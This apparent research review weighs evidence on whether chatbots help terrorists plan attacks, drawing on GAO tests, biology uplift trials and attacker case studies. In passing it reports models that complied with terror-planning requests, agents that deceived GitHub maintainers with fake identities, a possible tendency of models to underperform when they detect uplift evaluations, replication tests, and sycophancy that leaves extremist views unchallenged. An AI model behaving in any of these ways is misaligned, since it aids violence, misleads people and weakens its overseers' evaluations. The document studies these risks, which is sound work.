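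Even if the estimate is right, the time saved is only in planning. If an attack needs six weeks of planning and another 20 weeks of preparation, cutting the planning to one day would shorten the total by less than a quarter. Losing those weeks could still matter, because an angry person may calm down, lose interest or alarm a relative while doing the research.

In a separate request to GAO in March 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked what is known about whether AI has changed actual extremists' ability to act. The committee warned that AI agents could plan and carry out tasks over long periods with little human direction. GAO's covert tests don't address either issue, because they show how products responded to investigators' prompts, with a human deciding what to ask at every stage.

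### The demonstration for Congress

Members of the House of Representatives had already seen language models produce violent plans. In April 2026, the committee hosted a closed-door session for members of both parties, led by Sam Hunter and Joel Elson of the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre that works with the Department of Homeland Security. According to NCITE (2026), students and members of Congress gave uncensored models scenarios involving attacks, explosives and other violence, and the models answered in detail. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and said it answered "in under three seconds".

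The speed is less remarkable than it sounds because the presenters used models without the refusals of mainstream products, so Garbarino had no safeguards to get past. Participants could also try ordinary, censored models for comparison, according to AI Law Wiki's *News House Jailbroken AI Demo Federal Framework 2026* (2026), but the presenters concealed the names of all the models. The session therefore showed members what removing the safeguards does, but not how well OpenAI's or Google's safeguards resist a persistent user.

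The demonstration is also weaker evidence than GAO's tests. Presenters choose examples that work, and the audience doesn't see any models that gave useless answers during preparation, so it can't estimate how often models give useful ones. GAO selected its products by popularity, assigned the scenarios at random and reported a result for every product. It then checked whether the answers were correct, whereas in a demonstration an answer that appears in three seconds can impress people even if it is wrong. Because NCITE concealed the models' names, outsiders could not repeat the demonstration.

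Members typed some of the requests themselves, so the demonstration was not entirely scripted. It also showed that a person who can run an altered model doesn't need to persist for 12 hours. NCITE repeated the demonstration at a committee showcase on 1 September. NCITE says one of its researchers showed congressional staff there how an altered model can provide detailed plans of a potential attack.

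*ICYMI—Politico* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement of the April session, also cited NCITE findings that extremists are increasingly turning to uncensored models. A demonstration shows what models can produce, so it can't support this claim about what extremists do.

### From a plan to an attack

GAO wrote that its investigators could have caused grave harm to the country if they had been "malicious actors and carried out the plans." But they stopped before carrying them out, at the point where an attacker would have had to start buying things, making them work and taking risks.

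Most complex attacks require a person to obtain certain items first. A plan can list those items and suggest where to get them, as some of GAO's plans did, but the person still has to pay for them and find sellers who won't refuse the sale or report it. GAO's published summary doesn't describe any attempt to obtain the items. A plan that looks complete may fail because an item is out of stock, too expensive or available only to licensed buyers.

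Carrying out a plan also takes skill, and reading a description of a physical task is different from doing it. Unlike a printed manual, a chatbot can answer questions when something goes wrong, but the user has to notice the problem and describe it correctly. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles using its model, ABC News reports. A missile is much harder to build than most terrorist weapons, and the attempt could have failed because of refusals, wrong answers or the engineering itself. The case shows that access to a model doesn't guarantee a result, but it provides little evidence about simpler attacks.

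Willingness to carry out an attack is harder to measure. GAO's investigators never had to decide whether to kill anyone, and many people who fantasise about violence never attempt it. A detailed plan might strengthen someone's resolve by making the idea feel more real, or discourage them by showing how difficult and dangerous the attack would be. Neither effect would show up in a test where the user is only pretending.

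The person must also avoid arrest until the attack, and somebody might notice any purchase, journey or conversation. Using a chatbot avoids the risk that a human adviser is an informant, but the provider may hold a record of the conversation. The advice on avoiding the police in GAO's bombing plans may have been good, but the investigators could not tell because no police force was looking for them.

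These obstacles multiply. If each probability below assumes that the person has got through the earlier stages, then

P(attack) = P(plan) × P(acquisition) × P(skill) × P(nerve) × P(no arrest)

In an invented example, the chance of success is 0.5 for acquisition, 0.5 for skill, 0.2 for nerve and 0.5 for avoiding arrest, so someone with a workable plan has a 2.5% chance of carrying out the attack. If only half of would-be attackers could make a workable plan by themselves, a model that gave everyone a plan would double the overall chance, from 1.25% to 2.5%. If nine in ten could make one themselves, the chance would rise only from 2.25% to 2.5%.

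The same plan can therefore help one group of would-be attackers a great deal and another hardly at all. The calculation also holds the later probabilities fixed, which may understate the model's effect, because good advice on acquisition or technique could raise those too. The later stages are demanding for the two kinds of attack that GAO chose, but much less so for an attack with a kitchen knife, where lack of nerve may be the main obstacle.

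## What does a connected model add to a search engine?

GAO conceded that the information in its four attack plans wasn't new. Sceptics about chatbots and terrorism argue that a model gives an attacker nothing by repeating material that anyone could already find online. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues instead that generative AI lets extremist groups research targets and methods at a level that search engines did not allow. Controlled trials can test which view is right, and most so far have concerned biological weapons.

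### Available and usable

The sceptics' argument is strongest when the answer is on one page, since a search engine finds the address of a politician's office as quickly as a chatbot does. It is weaker when the relevant facts are spread across dozens of pages, some of them wrong, because a person using a search engine then has to guess the search terms, decide which pages to trust and work out which advice applies to them. A model can do much of this work, and redo it when the person's circumstances change.

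More than a dozen specialists probed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026, for help with biological and chemical weapons. They reported that it could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into a single session. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that this impression might be partly an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests, however, that people with some university training may benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

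Recent evidence supports Europol's point that a model can fit an explanation to its reader. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models can write laboratory instructions suited to the reader's level of knowledge within seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. On questions about failed experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts.

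Unlike a search engine, a model could tell users that their idea won't work, but Claude Mythos Preview often failed to do so. Experts who graded plans made with it found cases where it had developed a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. They also complained that it stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and one said it had proposed wrong solutions "which would actually guarantee failure". Web pages contain mistakes too, but a careful reader can often see who wrote a page and compare it with others.

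Refusals also make a model less useful, though perhaps less so than errors do. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a refusal is easy to recognise, so a determined user looks for another route. A plausible wrong answer can make the same user more confident in an approach that won't work. Providers could hardly make models mislead suspicious-looking users on purpose, because the models would also mislead students and doctors.

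Text is also a poor way to teach tacit skills, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had beginners work in a laboratory for eight weeks, some with language models and some without. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. The limits of text matter for any attack that depends on practised handling, but much less for choosing a date or writing a message.

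### What the connection adds

A connected model can decide what to look up, which a search engine leaves to the user. Access to current facts adds little by itself, since anyone with a search engine has it too. The UK AI Security Institute gave models web search and other tools, then set them a biological design task with only high-level instructions. The models could find the components they needed in online databases without being told which ones to look for or where. They still struggled to complete the whole design, for example because they put the parts in the wrong order.

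Connecting a model can also make it less likely to refuse. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared the same models with and without the ability to retrieve text from Wikipedia or the web. Retrieval lowered their safety scores on two sets of harmful requests. Larger versions of Google's Gemma model generally scored better than smaller ones, but retrieval lowered scores at every size tested.

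Finding harmful pages and copying them may not be the full explanation. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 web pages, sorted by their stance on the harmful behaviour. Even pages that warned against the behaviour increased harmful compliance, by 25% on average compared with no retrieval. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark tested models without tools, so its refusal rates may be too high for connected products. However, commercial products may have extra filters that the agents in the 2026 paper lacked.

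Agents can also act on the results of a search. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, including on harmful tasks. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Simulated users made the requests, and simulated tools replaced real websites and services. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests to plan terrorist attacks with little resistance, while Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own models.

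These results are closer to a worst case than to an ordinary conversation. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*, the models had instructions that encouraged them to comply. Some requests involved buying dangerous materials, but the tools were simulated, so the tests could not show whether a real seller existed or would have delivered anything. Both companies have since replaced all six models.

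More recent agents have dealt with real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (August 2026) described tests in which models created fake identities on the code-sharing website GitHub, manipulated people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. The tests weren't about violence, but they leave little doubt that an agent can approach strangers and mislead them.

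Agents have also become better at buying things. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could copy themselves to other computers, which involves tasks such as paying for computing power. The best model succeeded in under 5% of attempts in early 2023, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, although the tasks were simplified.

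A search engine doesn't send emails or buy anything, so for actions like these, a connected model should be compared with the person doing the work or finding someone else who will. An agent saves only a few minutes by writing one email, but it does the work of several people if it writes 5,000 and answers the replies. Work on that scale is mainly useful for raising money.

### The first trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early controlled trial by RAND, an American research organisation, using models from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams of three planned a hypothetical attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. AI CERTs reports that each team could spend up to 80 hours on its plan, that experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale, and that plans made with a model scored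 0.22 points lower.

That difference is tiny. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) give its p-value as 0.64 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack.

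OpenAI published a larger trial in the same month, with 50 experts and 50 students. Some had GPT-4 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

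Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either result as conclusive, because both studies had substantial limitations. The results are still often cited as evidence that chatbots add nothing to a search engine. A study of fifteen teams could have detected a very large effect, but differences between the teams would easily have hidden a moderate one. The models tested are also long out of date.

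### Better models and written plans

Later trials of written work have mostly favoured the model. Anthropic ran several that compared AI with the internet, arguing that researchers should use this comparison because the internet is the most accessible alternative. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude used a version without safeguards. According to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of trials, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. In groups of this size, one or two unusually good participants can change the average considerably. The Future of Life Institute looked for such trials at seven companies and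 credited only Anthropic with running one.

The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing something feasible, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not the same as probability. If *p* is the probability of success, then

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, multiplying their odds by 4.7 would give a success rate of about 34%, rather than 47%. The interval is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

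Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, the research organisation SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight sets of biology problems. Novices had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with models could choose among several, including Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. They answered just over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices using only the internet, a large gain of about 12 percentage points. The study's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is another odds ratio. On three of the four problem sets with scores for experts, the novices with models did better than experts using the internet.

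The written answers in the study suggest that correcting errors contributed more to the gain than participants reported. Access to a model raised the rate at which they corrected major errors by 37 percentage points, while the amount of independent research hardly changed. That estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 6 to 67 points, and it relies on classification by software. Participants most often said that explanations and finding information had been the most useful help, and only 12% chose the detection of errors.

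One task suggests instead that models help by finding information. The researchers gave everyone the most important published paper at the start, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. Novices with models scored 0.53 and the others 0.58. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper removed the hardest part of the task. If so, a model may add little for a person who already has the right document. This evidence is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

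Models working alone often did better than novices using models, presumably because the novices asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Anthropic found something similar when it tested Claude Mythos Preview with people who had doctorates in biology. They had 16 hours to write laboratory instructions, which graders checked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. The 12 people with the model made an average of 4.3 of these errors, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Five attempts by the model as an agent, without a person, averaged 4.0. A user's lack of skill may therefore matter less on written work as agents improve. But neither the participants nor the agent produced complete instructions.

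Gupta and colleagues, mostly at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran by far the largest planning trial. Their 527 participants had little scientific training and worked on hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots. One group had a search engine, and another had an unreleased model. A third group planned without the model on the first day, then used it to revise their plans on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

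The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The gain had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Across the four fields, experts rated 19% to 69% of the model's instruction as equal to an expert's, so good instruction often failed to produce a much better plan. Amazon then retrained the model and changed its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat of the test.

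This standard is demanding because even a doubling of a plan's chance of success may not count as material. If experts put that chance at 7% without the model and 14% with it, the increase is only seven points on a scale of 100. But the comparison can also overstate the model's effect, because no group revised its plans without the model. People who spend another four hours on a plan will usually improve it anyway, and the measured effect includes that improvement.

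### From paper to the laboratory

It is easier to test whether a model can write instructions than whether people can follow them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory work, five with an AI model and five without. The group with the model tended to do better, but ten people are too few to show whether the difference was real.

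Hong and colleagues' trial at the research organisation Active Site was much larger. They randomly assigned 77 beginners to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

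The models helped more with parts of the work. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The model group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit, but a fourfold gain like the headline figure from the written tests is unlikely.

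The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people completed the core tasks. If models had doubled the odds of completion, a trial with these success rates would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to succeed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* argues that observing novices during 156 hours of safer tasks could still give some insight into how they might handle more complex ones.

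Records of participants' activity help explain the models' disappointing results. People with models asked for laboratory materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct, because the models often recommended the wrong materials. Over the eight weeks, people using models came to find them less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. People who used the models more weren't more successful on the cell-growing task. In contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model. It has published few details, so it is hard to say whether the tasks, the models or the participants account for the difference.

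Both sets of results concern models that are more than a year old. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 critique, reports that Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. That judgement is stricter than the published laboratory trials require. The critique agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably could not replace the experts needed for a novel weapon, but objects that Anthropic relied on very small panels, with only three experts for chemical weapons, and had no outside body check the result.

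### What should the comparison group have?

The control groups in these trials had less help than ordinary internet users can get. Hong and colleagues blocked the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results, and Zhang and colleagues had participants avoid them. The participants also couldn't ask other people for help. In Hong and colleagues' trial, they could read discussion forums but not post, although an actual attacker might avoid posting too, for fear of being reported. These rules are sensible for measuring what AI adds, but by late 2026 an ordinary web search often involves some AI.

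A company deciding whether to release a model may care more about what it adds to the models people can already download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that made this comparison, in which novices wrote biological plans with either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Reflection concluded that neither gave material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and included an outlier. Comparing two models can show whether the new one is more dangerous than the old one, but doesn't measure how much either adds to a search engine. If every company used its competitors' latest models as the baseline, each release could look harmless while the help available to everyone kept growing.

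The models' behaviour may also distort the results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a model that recognises an uplift trial may perform below its ability. In that case, a small effect would be weak evidence that the model provides little uplift.

### Beyond biology

No controlled trial of uplift for conventional attacks or fraud appears to be public. The 11 studies in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, including their own, all concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mostly biological ones. Companies and governments have concentrated on these weapons because they could kill the most people, but someone planning a shooting or a fraudulent appeal for donations has different needs.

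Easy tasks leave little room for uplift. If 90% of people can complete a task with a search engine, a perfect model can add only ten percentage points. Very hard tasks may also show little uplift because almost everyone fails, as happened with the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial. The trial's clearest difference appeared on a task that about half of the internet group could do. By analogy, a model would probably add most to a plan with many interdependent parts, such as timing, travel and equipment.

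In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), researchers had people look up facts about British political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and both groups learned about the same amount. Someone with a similarly easy task, such as looking up a few facts for an attack, may also gain little besides convenience. The models made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the problems required people to combine facts and reason about them.

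The contrast between written and laboratory work should partly carry over to conventional attacks. Choosing a date, comparing routes and drafting a timetable are desk tasks, so the trials of written plans are a better guide to them than the laboratory trials. But a model can learn virology from a large published literature with established methods, whereas much of what matters in a conventional attack is specific to one place and day, and a model may have no reliable source for it.

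Several of the biology trials used models with some or all safeguards switched off, so they measured what the models could do rather than what a customer would receive. The UK AI Security Institute found that providers had protected models much better against biological misuse than against most other kinds. A user asking about a conventional attack may therefore get answers closer to what the model can do without safeguards.

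Fraud resembles the biology trials even less, because its success depends on how other people respond. A persuasive description can't make a flawed laboratory procedure work, but a false appeal for money can succeed despite poor reasoning and invented facts if donors don't check them.

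## Have lone attackers used chatbots, and did it change what they could do?

Lone attackers have used chatbots. Since the start of 2025, police and researchers in several countries have described people who consulted one before setting off a bomb, stabbing classmates or planning to attack a school. Cases in which the attacker did something he couldn't have done without the chatbot are much harder to find. A controlled trial can measure how much a chatbot helps by comparing people who have one with people who don't, but nobody can rerun a real attack without the chatbot. The nearest substitute is to look at what an attacker asked, what he got back and what he already knew.

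### Counting the cases

Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova analysed twelve violent plots in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. They concentrate on Europe and North America, and on AI's use in preparing attacks rather than in propaganda, which extremists already produce with AI in large amounts. They count at least eleven plots since the beginning of 2025, so one of the twelve may be older.

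Their opening example is a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI "in the potential planning of an attack" but have released few details. An allegation like this is enough to put a case on a list, even though it doesn't show what the teenager asked, whether the chatbot refused, or whether any answer was useful.

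ICCT describes AI as "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities" and the twelve plots as "supported by AI chatbots". The number of plots doesn't establish either claim, because a plot involves a chatbot if the plotter consulted one, whether the answers helped him, misled him or made no difference.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a longer list, which by July 2026 held more than 30 public cases of AI acting as an "operational assistant", involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). The list covers mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so it can include attackers with no political motive. It also covers groups and attacks outside the West. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports the organisation's finding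 that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

The 70 deaths are the total killed in attacks where AI played some part in the preparation, and a single attack with many victims can account for a large share of them. Estimating how many of these people died because of AI would require working out whether each attack would have happened, and killed as many people, without it.

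In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) draw on their own database of that year's plots and attacks to identify three kinds of use. Attackers learned about subjects ranging from how to keep their activities secret to how explosives work, made pictures of the attack they had in mind, and refined their tactics in conversation by asking for guidance that fitted their own situation. A picture of an imagined attack teaches the attacker nothing, but making one may be a kind of rehearsal, or simply a fantasy that the person would once have drawn by hand.

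Both the title and the text of their article describe a rise in such cases. Small Wars Journal (2026), a military affairs publication, later cited the survey as evidence that terrorists were extending their use of commercial models beyond propaganda. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) went further in its account of a report by the Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors jihadist groups. By contrast, Wells (2025), a security consultant who used to head research at the UN's counterterrorism directorate, found in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* that terrorists' use of generative AI remained "largely ad hoc and experimental".

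Cases could rise simply because many people, including extremists, now ask chatbots what they used to ask search engines. Suppose that 40 people plan attacks each year and use chatbots at the same rate as everyone else. If the share of people who use chatbots for research grows from a quarter to a half, the number of plots involving AI will double from 10 to 20, even though the attackers are no more numerous or capable than before. Wells expected this and warned that it would take careful analysis to tell real innovation from the everyday habits of people who happen to be extremists.

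Europol's annual terrorism report, *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), records 45 terrorist attacks and 486 arrests in the European Union in 2025. ICCT's eleven plots span two continents and almost 22 months. Even if all eleven had occurred in the EU in 2025 and Europol had counted them, they would be only about a quarter of the total. The documented share is therefore modest, but the real share could be higher because police may not look for chatbot conversations or may not publish what they find.

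### Las Vegas, January 2025

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old American soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven other people. Within a week, the Las Vegas police said he had consulted ChatGPT while preparing. The sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device.

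The police said that Livelsberger had asked about explosives and ammunition, and whether a consumer product was legal in a neighbouring state. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* describes him as seeking guidance on explosives and tactics. The public knows less about ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said that it had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. The company had an obvious interest in saying this, but a search engine could plausibly have answered the questions that the police listed.

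Livelsberger also had relevant experience. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) describes him as a decorated member of the Army's Special Forces. A soldier with that background knows a good deal about weapons and planning, and has colleagues and manuals to learn from. An official at the federal firearms and explosives agency said at the time that the device was less sophisticated than he would have expected from someone with that experience. Any help ChatGPT gave therefore didn't make the device more sophisticated than his training alone would have suggested.

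The best-known American case is therefore weak evidence of uplift. It doesn't count for much against uplift either, because a chatbot has the least to offer an expert and might have helped an untrained person asking the same questions much more. The case may also not be terrorism. Livelsberger denied in a note that the explosion was a terrorist attack, and Wells, who discusses this case and two other violent ones, considers the classification unclear in at least two of the three.

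### Pirkkala, May 2025

The attacker in Pirkkala, a town in southern Finland, was a 16-year-old boy with no comparable training. In May 2025 he stabbed three girls at his school, all of whom survived. According to Varga, he used ChatGPT over six months of preparation. Wells reports that he used it to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack, and the Irish Examiner also mentions a manifesto and a plan.

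The manifesto is the best clue to what the attacker wanted. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) quotes it as stating a wish to do something "significant" and "exciting". An EU document on this kind of violence found no political motive. An article from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) quotes a passage in which he says he chose girls because they were "easier targets" and because he liked the idea of hurting them. Cook adds that the attacker allegedly sent the manifesto to WhatsApp groups and filmed the stabbing with Snapchat. He also asked online for someone to keep the video for him until he got out.

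None of this required much knowledge, because he attacked people he could approach every school day with a weapon he needed no instructions to use. As in the Las Vegas case, the public accounts describe the purpose of the conversations in much more detail than the replies, so nobody outside the investigation can identify an answer that made the stabbing possible. The clearest help was with writing. ChatGPT could have made the manifesto longer or more fluent than a 16-year-old would have managed alone, which matters to an attacker who wants an audience but would not have made him more able to injure people.

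GAO estimated that chatbots can shorten the planning of an attack from weeks or months to hours, but the boy in Pirkkala had a chatbot and still took half a year. He may have needed that long to make up his mind, or he may have been waiting for something. In either case, planning was probably not what delayed him, and faster answers would have saved him little time. If the conversations made a difference, they more likely kept him occupied with the idea for six months and made it seem more real than taught him something. The published accounts don't establish that either.

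### Attacks that needed more knowledge

Bombings are a better test of technical help. In May 2025, a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Varga reports that the bomber had used an AI chatbot to research explosives. If a chatbot can enable an amateur to carry out a bombing, the effect should be visible in cases like this.

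But the bomber also had human help. Federal prosecutors charged a second man with supplying him with large quantities of material, some of it months before the attack. An accomplice can send material, which a chatbot can't, and may well offer advice too. The chatbot may have corrected a mistake that would have ruined the attempt, or it may equally have repeated what the two men already knew. Determining which happened would require the full conversation and an expert's view of how the plan changed after it.

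There is even less evidence in a New York case. In June 2025, police arrested a man for throwing a homemade explosive device onto subway tracks, and he said he had "used AI" to help make it. Wells includes the incident in his survey but reports the use of AI as the man's own claim. A suspect might say this because it is true, to sound modern, or to shift some of the blame.

Wells reviewed the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases and concluded that none of the public cases appeared to show AI providing a technique or capability that the attacker would have struggled to get elsewhere. He wrote this in September 2025, before most of the 2026 plots came to light, and models have improved a good deal since. His conclusion still fairly describes the three cases he examined.

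### The case for doubt

In May 2026, terrorism scholars made a broader sceptical argument, starting from the idea of an affordance. An affordance is something a tool lets a particular person do, whether or not its designers intended it. Terrorists have often found uses for ordinary products that the manufacturers would not have expected. But an affordance can also be false, meaning that the tool looks useful for some purpose but isn't, as when a chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer.

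The scholars then judge generative AI by what it can do for terrorists, how easily they can get it, and what it achieves in practice. They grant that it is easy to get, since chatbots are cheap or free and open to anyone with internet access. They find that AI speeds up some work but makes little possible that was impossible before. Terrorists have scouted targets from their laptops with commercial tools for years, and a model mainly helps them get through the same material faster. Using one also brings them new risks, because it may invent facts and the conversation may serve as evidence or give advance warning.

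The argument rests largely on history. In the early 2000s, governments feared that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, and later that they would cripple countries through cyberattacks. So far, nobody has confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. In the same years, attackers killed many people with knives and vehicles. The new technology that mattered most to them was livestreaming, which let them broadcast their attacks. On this view, terrorists adopt new means of communication early but tend to stay with methods of attack that are cheap, familiar and reliable. The scholars also worry that work on imagined threats takes security services' time away from real ones.

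Broekaert and Clarke have also warned, writing about the Islamic State, against assuming that terrorists master new technology quickly. Broekaert also co-wrote the 2025 survey that found a surge in AI use. The two positions are compatible because attackers can pick up a consumer product as soon as it is popular and still be bad at getting anything new out of it. For example, the man who drove into a crowd in New Orleans on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion had scouted the area with consumer smart glasses, but his main weapon was a truck.

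The sceptics are right that most of the imagined scenarios lack a real example. But their claim that there is "limited evidence" of greater capability is less reassuring than it sounds, because few people have looked. A systematic review of research on AI and terrorism found 28 suitable studies, and only one mentioned, in passing, the advantage of easier access to information. The argument from history is also based mostly on organisations and exotic weapons, so it applies less to a teenager who already uses a chatbot on his phone for most other things.

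### Small gains for unskilled people

One reply to the sceptics is that asking whether AI transforms terrorism sets the bar too high, because an unskilled person may only need a misunderstanding cleared up or a next step suggested. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts among AI's greatest benefits to terrorists that it lets people with less training do things only experts could do before. On this argument, someone with no relevant experience would be a better person to study than Livelsberger.

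Cook reports that about half of the 45 attacks in the EU in 2025 failed or were foiled, and that the attacks killed six people in all. If better advice had made one in ten of the 22 or so unsuccessful attempts succeed, there would have been about two more completed attacks that year. This would be terrible for the victims but hardly visible in the annual statistics, which vary by more than that for other reasons. An effect of this size could exist for years before anyone could demonstrate it by counting attacks.

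However, a chatbot's advice can only rescue an attempt that would have failed because the attacker lacked knowledge. Police foil many plots because somebody reports the plotter or because he confides in an informant, and a chatbot doesn't stop him from talking about his plans. Europol also found that most attacks and plots in 2025 involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods, and someone who has settled on a simple method has little left to learn. The argument is therefore strongest for people who would have chosen a simple method but attempt a more ambitious one because a chatbot made it look manageable. Some of them would succeed, but others would fail when they could have carried out a simpler attack, so the overall effect on casualties isn't obvious.

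A more pointed reply starts from the sceptics' own claim that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect. If so, an open-weight model with its refusals removed would suit them very well, since it runs on a private computer without a provider monitoring it. This is a good argument that such models will spread among extremists, but it doesn't show that they will make extremists much more capable, which is what the sceptics dispute.

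It may be more useful to compare a chatbot with a human adviser than with a manual. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), the terrorism researcher Rueben Dass compares chatbots with the Islamic State's virtual planners, who coached attackers in other countries through messaging apps in the 2010s. Like a virtual planner, a chatbot can fit its advice to the person's situation, which is the third use that Broekaert and Webber identified, and it is available at any hour. But a virtual planner wanted the attack to happen, and he could put the attacker in touch with other people, press him when he hesitated, and claim the attack for the organisation afterwards. Unless someone has altered it, a chatbot has been trained to discourage violence, even if it often fails to do so.

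### Encouragement without information

A chatbot can also help an attacker by urging them on when they hesitate, and a second group of critics thinks this matters more than the facts it provides. Varga, a counterterrorism trainer at the US Department of Homeland Security, argues that officials are wrong to treat a chatbot only as a tool that extremists use. He thinks it is also an environment that can shape what a person believes and intends, without any extremist on the other end.

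Varga's argument begins with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Somebody who complains to friends about a hated group will usually meet some resistance, and Varga thinks this is part of why most people with radical views never act on them. A chatbot may offer less resistance. Over weeks of conversation, each extreme remark that goes unchallenged becomes the starting point for the next. The user may also grow attached to the chatbot and come to see the resulting beliefs as entirely his own, since he has heard them in his own words. Programmes that work by discrediting a recruiter would then have nobody to target.

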